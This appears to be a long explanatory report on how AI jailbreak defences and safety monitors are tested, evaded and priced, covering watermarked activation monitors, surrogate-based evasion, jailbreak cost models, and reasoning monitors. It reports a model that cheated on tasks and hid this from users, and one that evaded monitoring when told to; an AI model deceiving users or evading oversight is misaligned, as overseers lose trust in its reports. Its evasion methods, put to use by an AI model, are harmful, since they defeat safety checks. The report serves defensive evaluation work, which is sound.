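According to Nasr and colleagues, testing standards fell when researchers turned to language models. Developers commonly tested defences against fixed lists of old jailbreaks, or with generic automated attacks that used little computation. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that a model reads. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. For most of the 12, the developers had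 originally reported attack success rates near zero.

Some of the attacks were automated and others came from a competition with more than 500 participants. The researchers compared the two on a subset of tasks, where automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants collectively succeeded every time. This supports the 2020 conclusion that automated tests are not enough.

The attackers in these tests had advantages that a customer of a hosted service may lack. Nasr and colleagues gave attackers a large amount of computing power. When they attacked detectors, their automated search also received the detector's confidence score and verdict, neither of which a provider has to reveal. The automated results therefore show that the detectors had weaknesses, but not how often an ordinary customer would find them. This objection applies less to the human results, because people succeeded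 in every case tested even with limited information and feedback.

Keeping information secret from an attacker protects a monitor only against attacks that need that information to succeed. Two of the 12 defences relied on information that their developers assumed the attacker wouldn't have. One of them still failed most of the time against an automated attack built without that information.

Some developers now report adaptive tests alongside fixed ones. Yin and colleagues' filter reduced the average attack success rate to 3.3% on fixed prompts. They then used 100 harmful requests to test it against three automated attacks that could revise their prompts after feedback from the defended service. The attacks succeeded 4%, 10% and 22% of the time.

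The 3.3% average was misleading even for fixed prompts. It averages results from nine sets of prompts, and on one, a collection of role-playing jailbreaks, the success rate was 24.9%. The tests used different requests, so 24.9% and 22% aren't directly comparable. But an attacker who had read the paper would try role-playing first, and might do about as well as the best automated search.

Behrouzi and colleagues also tried an automated attack that used only queries. On Phi-4, one of the models they retrained, it succeeded in 0.78% of 20,000 queries before the retraining and 0.03% afterwards. The attack was already weak before the retraining, so the test provides little evidence of how the model would resist a stronger one. A rate of 0.03% is still six successes in 20,000 queries, which may be enough for an attacker who needs a single answer and can send that many.

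### Activation watermarking

Activation watermarking is the method behind the keyed monitor that Aremu and colleagues designed to resist an attacker with a good surrogate.

They define an adaptive attacker more narrowly than the 2018 paper does. Consider a family of monitors that differ only in their keys, where D_k is the monitor with key k. An attack is adaptive to the family if the attacker, while preparing it, queries a member D_k′ and uses its score or verdict to create or select prompts. All other attacks are non-adaptive, even if the attacker revises a prompt each time the model refuses. Someone who reads about the monitor and thinks of a way around it, but doesn't test the idea on a copy, is adaptive only under the 2018 definition.

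#### The key, the score and the threshold

The activations at each layer of a model form a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a direction in a space with that many dimensions. The provider uses the key to draw a random secret direction, w. Fine-tuning then turns the activations towards w in harmful responses and away from w in harmless ones.

For each token t (a word or part of a word), the alignment between the activations h_t and the secret direction is their cosine similarity:

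c_t = ⟨h_t, w⟩ / (‖h_t‖ ‖w‖).

The value is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. During training, the quantity to minimise for each token is

KL_t − λa_t c_t for harmful responses, and
KL_t + λa_t c_t for harmless ones.

KL_t measures how far the model's next-token predictions have moved from the original model's, so this term discourages changes to ordinary behaviour. The constant λ sets the strength of the watermark. The weight a_t rises from 0 where harmful content begins to 1 at the end of the response, because harmful text tends to become more explicit as it goes on.

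When the service is running, the monitor computes a weighted average of the alignments over the whole response:

T = Σ b_t c_t / Σ b_t, where b_t = t/n for the t-th of n tokens.

For example, a response of four tokens might have alignments of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. The weights are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so the score is 0.675 / 2.5 = 0.27. The unweighted average would be 0.2. The monitor flags the response if the score exceeds a threshold τ.

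The researchers set τ once for each key, before running any attacks, to give a false-positive rate of 1%, and left it unchanged afterwards.

The random direction distinguishes this monitor from an ordinary activation probe. A probe is trained to find a direction that the model already uses to represent harm, so an attacker with the base model can train a second probe and find much the same direction. But two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so a surrogate with the wrong key measures something different.

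#### Evasion with and without a surrogate

The researchers watermarked Qwen2.5-7B, a small public model, and compared their keyed monitor with two public guard models and an ordinary probe. Their strongest attack was AutoDAN, an automated search for jailbreaks. The non-adaptive version searched only for prompts that produced harmful responses. The surrogate-based version also had to evade a stand-in for the monitor being tested: a smaller Qwen guard model for the two guard models, a separately trained probe for the probe, and a watermark with a different key for the keyed monitor.

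This table gives each monitor's evasion rate at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Monitor | Non-adaptive AutoDAN | Surrogate-based AutoDAN | Worse result for the provider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Keyed monitor | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.68 |

An attacker facing the keyed monitor would have no reason to use the surrogate-based attack, because the non-adaptive one is simpler and evades the monitor 68% of the time. Aremu and colleagues nevertheless emphasise the surrogate-based results, where the keyed monitor has its largest lead. When each monitor is judged by its worse result, the keyed one still comes first, but its lead is smaller. It misses 68% of harmful responses, compared with 88% for the better guard model.

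The researchers explain the drop from 0.68 to 0.37 by noting that evading one random key doesn't transfer to another. That explains why practicing on a surrogate with the wrong key didn't help the attacker, but not why it made the attack so much worse. Perhaps the additional goal led the search to different prompts, whose responses happened to align more closely with the real key.

The surrogate also weakened the attack on both guard models. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to check that their adaptive attacks do better than any others, and only the attack on the ordinary probe meets that standard. The 0.37 figure is therefore weak evidence about what a skilled adaptive attacker could achieve.

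The comparison may also overstate how well the guard models resist evasion. Both are public, so an attacker who knew which one the provider used could practise on that exact model instead of a smaller related one. Evasion could then approach 100%, by Aremu and colleagues' argument about exact copies. An attacker can't do the same to the keyed monitor without the key, and the table doesn't capture this advantage.

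Results were similar for the other non-adaptive attacks. The keyed monitor had the lowest evasion rate on three of the four types tested. The ordinary probe did better on the fourth, a set of simple disguises such as encoded text, missing 33% of harmful responses compared with the keyed monitor's 46%. One role-playing attack that needed no search evaded the keyed monitor 67% of the time, almost as often as AutoDAN.

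Many harmful AutoDAN responses score only a little above typical harmless ones, so the keyed monitor misses them when its threshold is set to flag just 1% of harmless exchanges. The monitor looks much stronger when measured by how often it ranks harmful responses above harmless ones, which it does for 90% of randomly chosen pairs.

#### How much protection the key gives

The researchers also prepared attacks on one key and tried them on others. Evasion ranged from 0.24 to 0.59 across pairs of keys, with a mean of 0.37. It was 1.00 when the keys matched because the researchers had kept only the prompts that evaded the first key. Such prompts lose much of their effect when the key changes, but the test didn't measure how hard they would be to find for someone who had stolen the key.

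A more ambitious attacker could practise on several keys at once. Out of 1,000 candidate prompts, 16 evaded four surrogate monitors with different keys, and six of those 16 also evaded a fifth. That 37.5% evasion rate is almost the same as after practising on one key. But with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is 18% to 61%, so the experiment doesn't rule out a substantial benefit from practising on more keys. The researchers suspect that some responses align weakly with every key, in which case an attacker who learned to produce them reliably would not need the key.

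Another test used a surrogate built on a different base model, Mistral-7B. Of the AutoDAN prompts prepared on it, 31.7% produced harmful responses from an unmonitored Qwen model, but 0.5% produced harmful and unflagged responses from the watermarked one. For prompts translated into other languages, the rate fell less, from 24.2% to 13.2%. The monitor may not account for all of these reductions, because the watermarked model had been fine-tuned and may have refused more often.

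In all these tests, language models decided which responses were harmful, so any blind spots they had affect the results.

#### The cost to the service

Watermarking changes the model itself, so any loss of ability affects every customer. Aremu and colleagues ran seven standard benchmarks on the model before and after watermarking, and averaged the results over ten random seeds. Accuracy fell from 76.6% to 74.9% on school mathematics problems and from 82.3% to 80.1% on programming tasks, the largest drop. Three other scores fell by 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points, and two barely changed. A separate guard model leaves the served model's abilities intact, but the provider must run a second model on every exchange. The keyed monitor needs only a small calculation on activations that the provider already has.

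The key is also harder to replace than a password. The watermark is in the weights, so a new key requires another round of fine-tuning and a new threshold. Fine-tuning this seven-billion-parameter model took about four hours on one graphics processor. Fine-tuning a much larger model would cost more, and the provider would want to repeat its quality and safety tests before switching over.

The provider can use several directions at once, one for each rule it wants to enforce. Researchers trained a model to memorise secrets about 20 invented people and gave each person a separate direction. When the model disclosed a secret, the monitor identified the right person 80% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. Invented personal records are much easier to tell apart than broad categories such as fraud and harassment, which overlap.

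#### Attackers who can query the monitor

Aremu and colleagues did not test attackers who can query the deployed monitor, and they make no claims about its robustness against them. Leaving such attackers out is reasonable while flags are only logged. It is less reasonable once the provider acts on the flags, because an attacker can then learn the monitor's verdict from a warning email or a suspended account, even if that verdict arrives days late and covers hundreds of exchanges.

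If the provider used the same monitor to block responses in real time, the attacker could try both versions of AutoDAN on each request and keep whichever got through, so even the rate of 0.68 might understate the risk. Repeated verdicts might also reveal something about the secret direction, which Carlini and colleagues' rule for acceptable secrets forbids. The experiments don't measure how many verdicts that would take.

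## What the attacker can spend

An attack success rate means little unless the tester also states how much effort the attacker could put in. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, give the example of two models asked to write a defamatory article about a public figure. One writes it immediately, while the other refuses nine times and complies on the tenth attempt. Both have an attack success rate of 100% if the attacker is allowed ten attempts, but the second model's rate is 0% if only one is allowed.

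A low success rate per attempt can therefore look safer than it is. In reports from November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, puts the chance that one jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker's chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance for one attempt. That chance would pass 50% after 12 attempts on Gemini and 50 on Astra.

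Repeated attempts at the same request are rarely independent, because a model that has refused a request will probably refuse it again. Timm and colleagues sent each of 360 harmful requests ten times to four models, without any jailbreak. Grok 4.5 gave at least one harmful answer to 15 of the requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Claude Fable 5 to none.

Adjusting the attack as the conversation develops usually helps more than repeating it. Cisco's *proprietary problems* compares single prompts with iterative multi-turn attacks on the same 15 models. The multi-turn attacks raised the success rate from 2.7% to 24.7% on GPT-5.4 and from 2.2% to 11.2% on Claude Opus 4.5. They lowered it on all three of Amazon's Nova models, so they were not simply stronger versions of the single prompts.

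### Six budgets

| Budget | What it gives the attacker | How a provider can make it go less far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queries | Attempts on the live service, and feedback from them | Rate limits |
| Money | Usage fees, accounts, computing power, hired help | Higher prices, which legitimate users also pay |
| Time | More ideas and more attempts | Patching jailbreaks soon after they appear |
| Expertise | Better guesses about what to try, and the ability to judge the answers | Defences that published methods don't beat |
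| Accounts | A way to continue after a suspension | Identity checks |
| Computing power | Private practice on surrogates | Keeping the model and monitor private |

Attackers can partly substitute one resource for another. Someone with a good surrogate model can use computing power instead of queries, and someone with money can open more accounts. But the scarcest resource often limits the attack. The attacker in the sample threat model has $5,000, ten accounts and 10,000 requests. If the provider suspended each account after 100 harmful requests, the attacker could make only 1,000 harmful requests, and most of the money might go unspent.

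The resources an attacker needs also depend on whether the attack is static or dynamic. Timm and colleagues call an attack static if the attacker prepares all of it in advance. A static attack can include a scripted follow-up message, and another language model can rewrite the prompt, as long as that model never sees the target's response. In a dynamic attack, the attacker repeatedly queries the target and changes the attack based on the results.

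A static attack takes little effort to try on many models and requests. Dynamic attacks take more, because each target needs its own search, but Timm and colleagues note that they can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where static attacks tend to stop improving. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against such systems.

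### The FAR.AI leaderboard

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, launched in July 2026, estimates the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak using static attacks. Timm and colleagues assembled 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources, which combine into more than 100 million possible jailbreaks. They drew 1,000 candidates at random, and one experienced red-teamer composed another 500.

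The researchers tested the candidates on 72 requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, they tested in stages. A candidate first had to work on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 new ones. It counted as universal if it then worked on at least 54 of the full 72, or 75%.

This table counts jailbreaks that were universal in at least one domain.

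| Model | Among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert candidates | Average spend per jailbreak found at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

On Grok, 77% of the expert's candidates were universal, compared with 6.3% of random ones. On Gemini, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. An attacker choosing at random would need to try about 12 times as many candidates on Grok, and 26 times as many on Gemini, to find the same number of universal ones. The expert had not tailored the candidates to any particular model, so a specialist who did might have more success.

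Neither Grok nor Gemini had a universal jailbreak in biology, where the grader's miss rate was highest. The services also blocked most plain biology requests before the model generated anything. Anthropic's service blocked every plain request to Fable 5 at that stage, in all five domains. GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have relied on other defences in some domains, because its service blocked under 3% of plain chemical requests before generation, yet no chemical jailbreak was universal.

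### The cost formula

The $58 and $278 figures are the total spent on random candidates divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. They imply total spending of about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. Timm and colleagues also model an attacker who needs only one universal jailbreak in one domain. This attacker takes candidates in random order, gives each a short screening test, runs a longer test on those that pass, and stops at the first success. The expected cost is

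C = c × [K₁ + s(K − K₁)] × (n / W) × R.

The first factor, c, is the average price of one attempt, calculated from the tokens used and the provider's price per token.

The bracketed term is the average number of attempts per candidate. Each candidate gets K₁ = 8 screening attempts and passes if at least half of them succeed. The share s that passes gets another 95 attempts, for a total of K = 103. Screening discards few good candidates. If the grader makes no mistakes, a jailbreak that works on 75% of requests has a 97% chance of passing.

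The third factor, n / W, is the average number of candidates the attacker must try. The pool contains n candidates, and W is the sum of their chances of passing both tests. If 1,000 candidates have chances that add up to 20, the attacker tries 50 on average.

The last factor, R, raises the cost when the successful jailbreaks resemble one another. It is 1 if they share only the building blocks common to every candidate. Timm and colleagues reason that ten versions of one idea expose a model less than ten different ideas do. But the attacker they describe draws candidates from a pool in random order, and so reaches the first success just as soon whether or not the successes are alike. The adjustment makes more sense as an allowance for patching, because a provider could block ten similar jailbreaks with one fix.

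For example, suppose an attempt costs $0.05, 10% of candidates pass the screening, the attacker tries 50 candidates on average, and R is 2. Each candidate takes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts, so the expected cost is $0.05 × 17.5 × 50 × 2 = $87.50. Without the similarity adjustment, it would be $43.75.

#### Why the longer test takes 103 attempts

A jailbreak that works on 75% of requests could score higher or lower in a short test by chance. Timm and colleagues choose the test length so that a jailbreak with a true success rate of 75% passes no more than 5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 85% passes at least 80% of the time.

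In a test of K attempts, the observed success rate varies around the true rate p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/K). This is 0.433/√K for a true rate of 75% and 0.357/√K for 85%. Using the normal approximation, the first condition requires a pass mark at least 1.645 standard deviations above 75%. The second requires it to be at least 0.842 standard deviations below 85%. The shortest test that satisfies both is the one where the two limits meet:

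0.75 + 1.645 × 0.433/√K = 0.85 − 0.842 × 0.357/√K.

This gives √K = (0.712 + 0.301)/0.10 = 10.13, so K = 102.6, which rounds up to 103. The pass mark is about 82%, or 85 successes out of 103.

The cost formula, however, uses a pass mark of 75%, or 78 successes. At that mark, a jailbreak with a true rate of 75% would pass nearly half the time instead of 5%. The model therefore includes the cost of running a strict test but applies a lenient pass mark, so its estimate is too low for an attacker who wants the certainty of the strict test. Many attackers would not want it, because someone with a single harmful request only needs an answer to that request and can skip the longer test.

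#### Two measures of cost

This table gives the modelled cost of finding one universal jailbreak. The figures in brackets are for an attacker who skips the screening and runs the full test on every candidate.

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical | $102 ($719) | $307 ($3,300) |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 ($838) | $393 ($2,800) |
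| Explosives | $164 ($925) | $316 ($1,900) |
| Cyber | $206 ($954) | $581 ($6,200) |

Modelled costs can differ widely from average spending. FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a cost of $24 for Grok in cyber, its weakest domain by average spending. The modelled cost for cyber is $206, the highest among the four domains where the researchers found anything. The longer test and the adjustment for similar jailbreaks may explain much of the difference.

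The launch statement overstates the result by describing $58 as enough to develop an attack that worked across every domain tested. The $58 average counts any jailbreak that was universal in at least one domain, and none was universal in biology.

FAR.AI's headline claim is that the cost of jailbreaking a model varies more than a hundredfold, from $58 to over $14,000. The first figure is average spending on Grok, while the second is a modelled minimum for the strongest models. Using modelled costs for both, the ratio is at least 139 for chemical requests but only 69 for cyber requests. The ranking of the models is more reliable than the ratio. Timm and colleagues varied the settings of their cost model and found that Grok was always the cheapest to jailbreak, followed by Gemini.

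Both measures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they exclude the time needed to build one. They also leave out the chance of suspension. Even on Grok, where about one in 16 random candidates was universal in some domain, screening alone would take more than 120 harmful requests.

#### What "over $14,200" means

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the modelled cost of a universal jailbreak is "over $14,200" in every domain. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for that price, so the figure comes from a statistical rule for experiments with no successes.

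A researcher who tests 1,000 random candidates and finds no universal jailbreaks can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about three in 1,000 such candidates are universal, because at that rate the chance of finding none would be e⁻³, or about 5%. An attacker drawing from the same source would therefore have to try at least 334 candidates on average. FAR.AI's formula converts this minimum into dollars.

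The bound applies to the average cost, and a lucky attacker could pay much less. If the true average were $14,200, an attacker who stopped after spending $5,000 would have about a 30% chance of success. If the pool's building blocks cannot produce a universal jailbreak for these models, no amount of money spent on them would be enough.

The bound applies only to these static attacks. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave says the test is deliberately not the hardest possible, because it leaves out attacks that adapt after each refusal. Such an attack might succeed for less than $14,200, or might fail after costing far more.

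It is also safer to treat $14,200 as a rough minimum than as an estimate for either model. FAR.AI gives the same bound for every model and domain without a success, whether or not the attacker uses the screening step. But according to the formula, skipping that step should make the search about 13 times as expensive when almost no candidates pass it.

The results also describe the services as they were in July 2026. FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard with each major release, and newer models have since appeared, including the two in Gray Swan's November reports. Gray Swan's single-attempt rates don't measure the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, so they can't be used to add those two models to FAR.AI's price list.

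### The Minimal Standard

Timm and colleagues used the same set of attacks to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if no known or easily discovered combination of the building blocks reliably produces usable help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. They set the bar at what developers can achieve with defences that others have already publicly described and deployed, including checks on prompts and responses, and monitors that read the model's reasoning or activations.

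The standard is most useful for identifying weak services, because a model that fails it is open to attacks that competitors already block. Models that pass may still be vulnerable to a dynamic attack. FAR.AI suggests that governments could make the standard a condition of public contracts.

A shared minimum for safeguards matters because attackers can choose their target. If several models can help equally well with a harmful task, the attacker only needs to break the one with the weakest safeguards, and strengthening the others doesn't make the task harder. A provider's safeguards make more difference when its model can do something that the others can't.

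### Expert hours

Some testers measure how long experts need to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading models released six months apart, both tested with requests about biological misuse. The first model took 10 minutes to jailbreak, because a publicly known attack worked. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, because the testers had to develop a new attack. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

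The time needed to jailbreak a model varies as much between topics and companies as between generations of models. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) says one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among recent models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. Davies attributes the improvement in resistance mainly to company investment in safeguards, and AISI found little correlation between a model's resistance and its general capability.

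Expert hours include the work of inventing an attack, which FAR.AI's dollar costs leave out. But they don't count the years the expert spent learning the craft, and a different expert might take much more or less time. The time needed can also drop sharply as soon as someone publishes a working jailbreak. Davies himself calls expert hours a "pretty rough metric".

Seven hours is also a small obstacle to someone who can hire an expert. At an illustrative $200 an hour, it would cost $1,400, a tenth of FAR.AI's bound. This shows that a skilled search can be cheap even against safeguards that were among the best of their time. The models are different, though, so it doesn't show that the safeguards on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol could be broken for the same price. By December 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested.

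### Computing power

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure effort by the number of arithmetic operations an attack uses, including those the target model performs. This lets them compare attacks whose attempts require very different amounts of computation. They plot the share of harmful requests that succeed against the average computation used per request, and record the point where the share reaches 50%. They tested three methods on ten open models with up to eight billion parameters, allowing ten attempts per request.

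On one model with no safety training, all three methods eventually succeeded on every request, so their final success rates don't show how much computation each needed. A gradient-based attack needed 59.3 trillion operations to reach a 50% success rate, compared with 9.2 trillion for fixed templates.

From the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to the seven-billion-parameter version, the computation needed to reach a 50% success rate rose 20-fold for the gradient attack but only 2.8-fold for templates, which still succeeded on 94% of requests to the larger version. Much of the larger model's apparent resistance to the gradient attack comes from its size, because a model with 14 times as many parameters needs about 14 times as much computation to process each token, even if the attack takes no more attempts.

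After extra safety training on a version of Qwen3, the success rate of templates barely changed, from 86% to 83%, while that of the gradient attack rose from 36% to 67%. A developer that tested only one method could have misjudged whether the training had helped.

The researchers also prepared gradient attacks on a small surrogate and tried them on Qwen3-8B, which stood in for a private model. The success rate levelled off at about 15% as computation on the surrogate increased. To raise it further, an attacker in that position would need a better surrogate or queries to the real service.

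The attacks in these experiments needed so little computing power that it would hardly limit anyone. The gradient attack took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or at most three minutes per request. However, someone attacking a hosted model pays the provider's price per token instead of running the target, and the experiments included no separate monitor, so the method of comparison is more useful to a provider than the particular numbers.

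### Amateurs, skilled groups and states

Timm and colleagues cite cases of lone individuals using AI models to plan bombings, the terrorist group Boko Haram using them in its operations, and states using them for cyberattacks. A provider needs a different test for each kind of attacker. The budgets in this table are illustrative.

| Attacker | Possible budget | Most relevant test |
| --- | --- | --- |
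| Lone amateur | A few hundred dollars, a few accounts, spare time, no experience of jailbreaking | Published jailbreaks, with a limited number of attempts |
| Skilled group | Tens of thousands of dollars, dozens of accounts, months of work by experienced people | Dynamic attacks by experts |
| State | Millions of dollars, many false identities, specialist teams and large computers | Long dynamic attacks with good surrogates, including tests that assume leaks |

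An amateur can afford FAR.AI's modelled search on Grok but probably can't build the toolkit. That may not matter if somebody else has already paid for a search and published the jailbreak, because copying it costs almost nothing. *Security Stress Test* (2026), another FAR.AI evaluation, found that low-skill attackers succeeded 98–100% of the time against DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A public jailbreak for the previous model worked without any changes.

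A threat model for amateurs therefore has to include how easily they can reuse a known attack. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) attributes a rating system to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Like Anthropic's draft scale, that system takes ease of use into account. Where no published jailbreak works, an amateur mainly lacks expertise, which they also need to tell whether a technical answer is correct.

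Needing $14,200 or seven hours of expert work would not stop a well-funded, skilled group. Accounts and time limit such a group more tightly if the provider notices the search and patches what it finds.

For a state, the cost of a jailbreak matters less than the cost of alternatives such as stealing the weights or training its own model. AISI notes that the cost of developing a model with a given capability has fallen quickly. It argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can still delay cheap, widespread access to dangerous capabilities, giving others time to prepare. That delay is likely to constrain amateurs and small groups more than a state that can build its own model.

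## How a monitor judges one exchange

Each attack attempt has to get past the checks on a single exchange, meaning one prompt and the model's response, regardless of the attacker's resources. Monitors read different parts of the exchange, and the part a monitor reads largely determines how early it can act and which attacks it misses.

| Monitor | What it reads | When it can act | Running cost | What it cannot see |
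| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input filter | The prompt | Before the model responds | A second model reads each prompt | What the model makes of the prompt |
| Output filter | The response | While the response is streaming | A second model reads every token | The prompt, which may explain the response |
| Exchange classifier | Prompt and response together | Before and during the response | As above, usually with a larger model | Anything the model doesn't put into words |
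| Reasoning monitor | The model's written reasoning, often with its actions | During the work or afterwards | A second model reads a lot of extra text | Reasoning that the model doesn't write down |
| Activation probe | The served model's internal values | Before and during the response | Almost nothing | Harm that doesn't resemble its training examples |

### Input and output filters

An input filter is often a small language model that reads the prompt and returns a score. If the score is too high, the provider refuses at once and saves the compute needed to generate a response. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that the company's input filter refuses almost all direct requests for restricted chemical and biological knowledge. This result may not apply to indirect requests, because a prompt can look harmless until the model starts working on it.

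An output filter can catch harmful content no matter how the attacker obtained it, unless the response makes sense only to someone who has read the prompt. Chat services stream their responses, so users see the words as the model produces them. Waiting for the complete response before filtering it would delay every user, but a filter that runs during streaming has to judge an unfinished response, and the provider can't take back text it has already sent.

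*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trained a streaming filter. Each training response has a single label y, which is 1 if the response as a whole is harmful and 0 if it isn't. After each token, the classifier estimates the probability p_t that y is 1, using only the tokens so far, and training penalises the gap between p_t and y at every position. In service, the provider stops the response the first time p_t exceeds a threshold, so the decision depends on the highest value p_t reaches. Training therefore gradually shifts from comparing y with each p_t to comparing it with the running maximum of p_t. Using the maximum from the start can make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token would affect what the classifier learns.

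### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's 2025 system combined an input filter with a streaming output filter. Both were trained on data generated from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules describing permitted and forbidden content. A language model used the rules to write thousands of harmless and harmful examples, which the developers then translated, paraphrased and disguised with known jailbreaks to make the training data more varied. The developers can cover a new danger by changing the rules and generating new data.

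The company tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that produced answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It invited 405 participants, of whom about 183 took an active part. Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent 4,720 hours trying, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unrestricted model. The most successful participant, across all of their reports, got answers to six questions in detail similar to an unrestricted model's.

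One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the output classifier had worked. The cause was a software error in the surrounding service, which let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged a response.

The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so the company could not have deployed it. The researchers then built a cheaper version that covered only chemical weapons. It added about 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points, and raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%. In automated tests, the model refused 95% of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them.

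The paper's abstract reports the thousands of hours of testing and the 0.38% figure together, but they describe different systems. People spent those hours attacking a version that refused nearly half of all traffic. The 0.38% figure belongs to another version, which faced only automated tests. Applying the improved method to the original, broader set of subjects gave a false-positive rate of about 1.74%.

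### Exchange classifiers

Further testing exposed a weakness in filtering prompts and responses separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which the prompt and the response each look harmless alone but are plainly harmful together. These attacks also made the model less capable, an effect known as a jailbreak tax. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. The gap between those two figures worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find versions that reduced accuracy less.

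Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which scores the prompt first and then scores the response in batches of tokens as the model produces it, using the prompt as context. They used their existing input classifier, which also worked well on whole exchanges without special training. But it was larger than the model they had used to check responses, so the new system needed about 50% more compute than the separate input and response classifiers.

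### Monitors that read the model's reasoning

Many current models reason in a written chain of thought before they answer or act. A monitor that reads it may find evidence that appears nowhere else. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) summarises tests by AISI in which GPT-5.6 Sol had an incentive to cheat on machine-learning tasks. In its reasoning, the model often described its strategy as cheating, then played this down or left it out in its message to the user. In a separate test of stealthy unwanted actions, monitors that saw only the model's actions were much less reliable than monitors that read its reasoning. Monitors that read the reasoning worked best on the raw text rather than a summary.

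With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced a monitor of this kind for customers' use of the model. It reads the chain of thought, the actions and the conversation, and checks whether the agent exceeds its instructions, for example by transferring sensitive data without permission. OpenAI uses other monitors for a different threat, customers who want harmful help. The monitor runs alongside the agent and can pause or end a conversation, but a harmful action can happen before it intervenes. For some requests to OpenAI's API, it can send an alert but can't pause anything, because nothing links one request to the next.

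Reading so much text takes significant compute, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The method also depends on the model continuing to write down what it is doing. OpenAI found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning, and most of the evidence comes from tests that instructed the model to hide. Still, the trend is bad for anyone who plans to rely on this kind of monitor.

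### Activation probes

An activation probe uses numbers that the served model computes anyway. In its simplest, linear form, it calculates a score at each token t,

z_t = W · ψ_t + b,

and converts it to a probability of harm,

p_t = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_t)).

Here ψ_t is the list of activations at that token, W is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is a learned constant. A score of 0 means a 50% probability, and a score of 3 means about 95%.

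For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the calculation takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many, for a separate monitor with four billion parameters.

The activations that a probe reads contain no information about the user beyond what is in the text the model has processed. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that the model computes its activations from this text, so an ideal monitor with all of it could do at least as well as any probe. Probes have a practical advantage because the served model, which is usually much larger than an affordable monitor, has already interpreted the text.

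Anthropic's probe reads every layer of the model. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, it did nearly as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, with about 1.4% of the attacks succeeding. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifier did, and the attackers had not been trying to fool a probe. In Aremu and colleagues' watermarking experiments, an ordinary probe on a small public model missed 93% of harmful responses when attackers had practised on a surrogate.

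#### Averaging over tokens

A single odd token can produce a high score in a harmless text. Cunningham and colleagues therefore train their probe on the average score over a sliding window of M = 16 tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−M+1)) / M.

If one token scores 8 and the other 15 score −2, the average is (8 − 30) / 16 = −1.375, or a probability of about 20%. Sixteen tokens in a row that score 3 still average 3. When the service is running, they replace the window with an exponential moving average,

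e_t = αz_t + (1 − α)e_(t−1),

where α is a constant between 0 and 1. The system then only has to store one number between tokens instead of the last 16.

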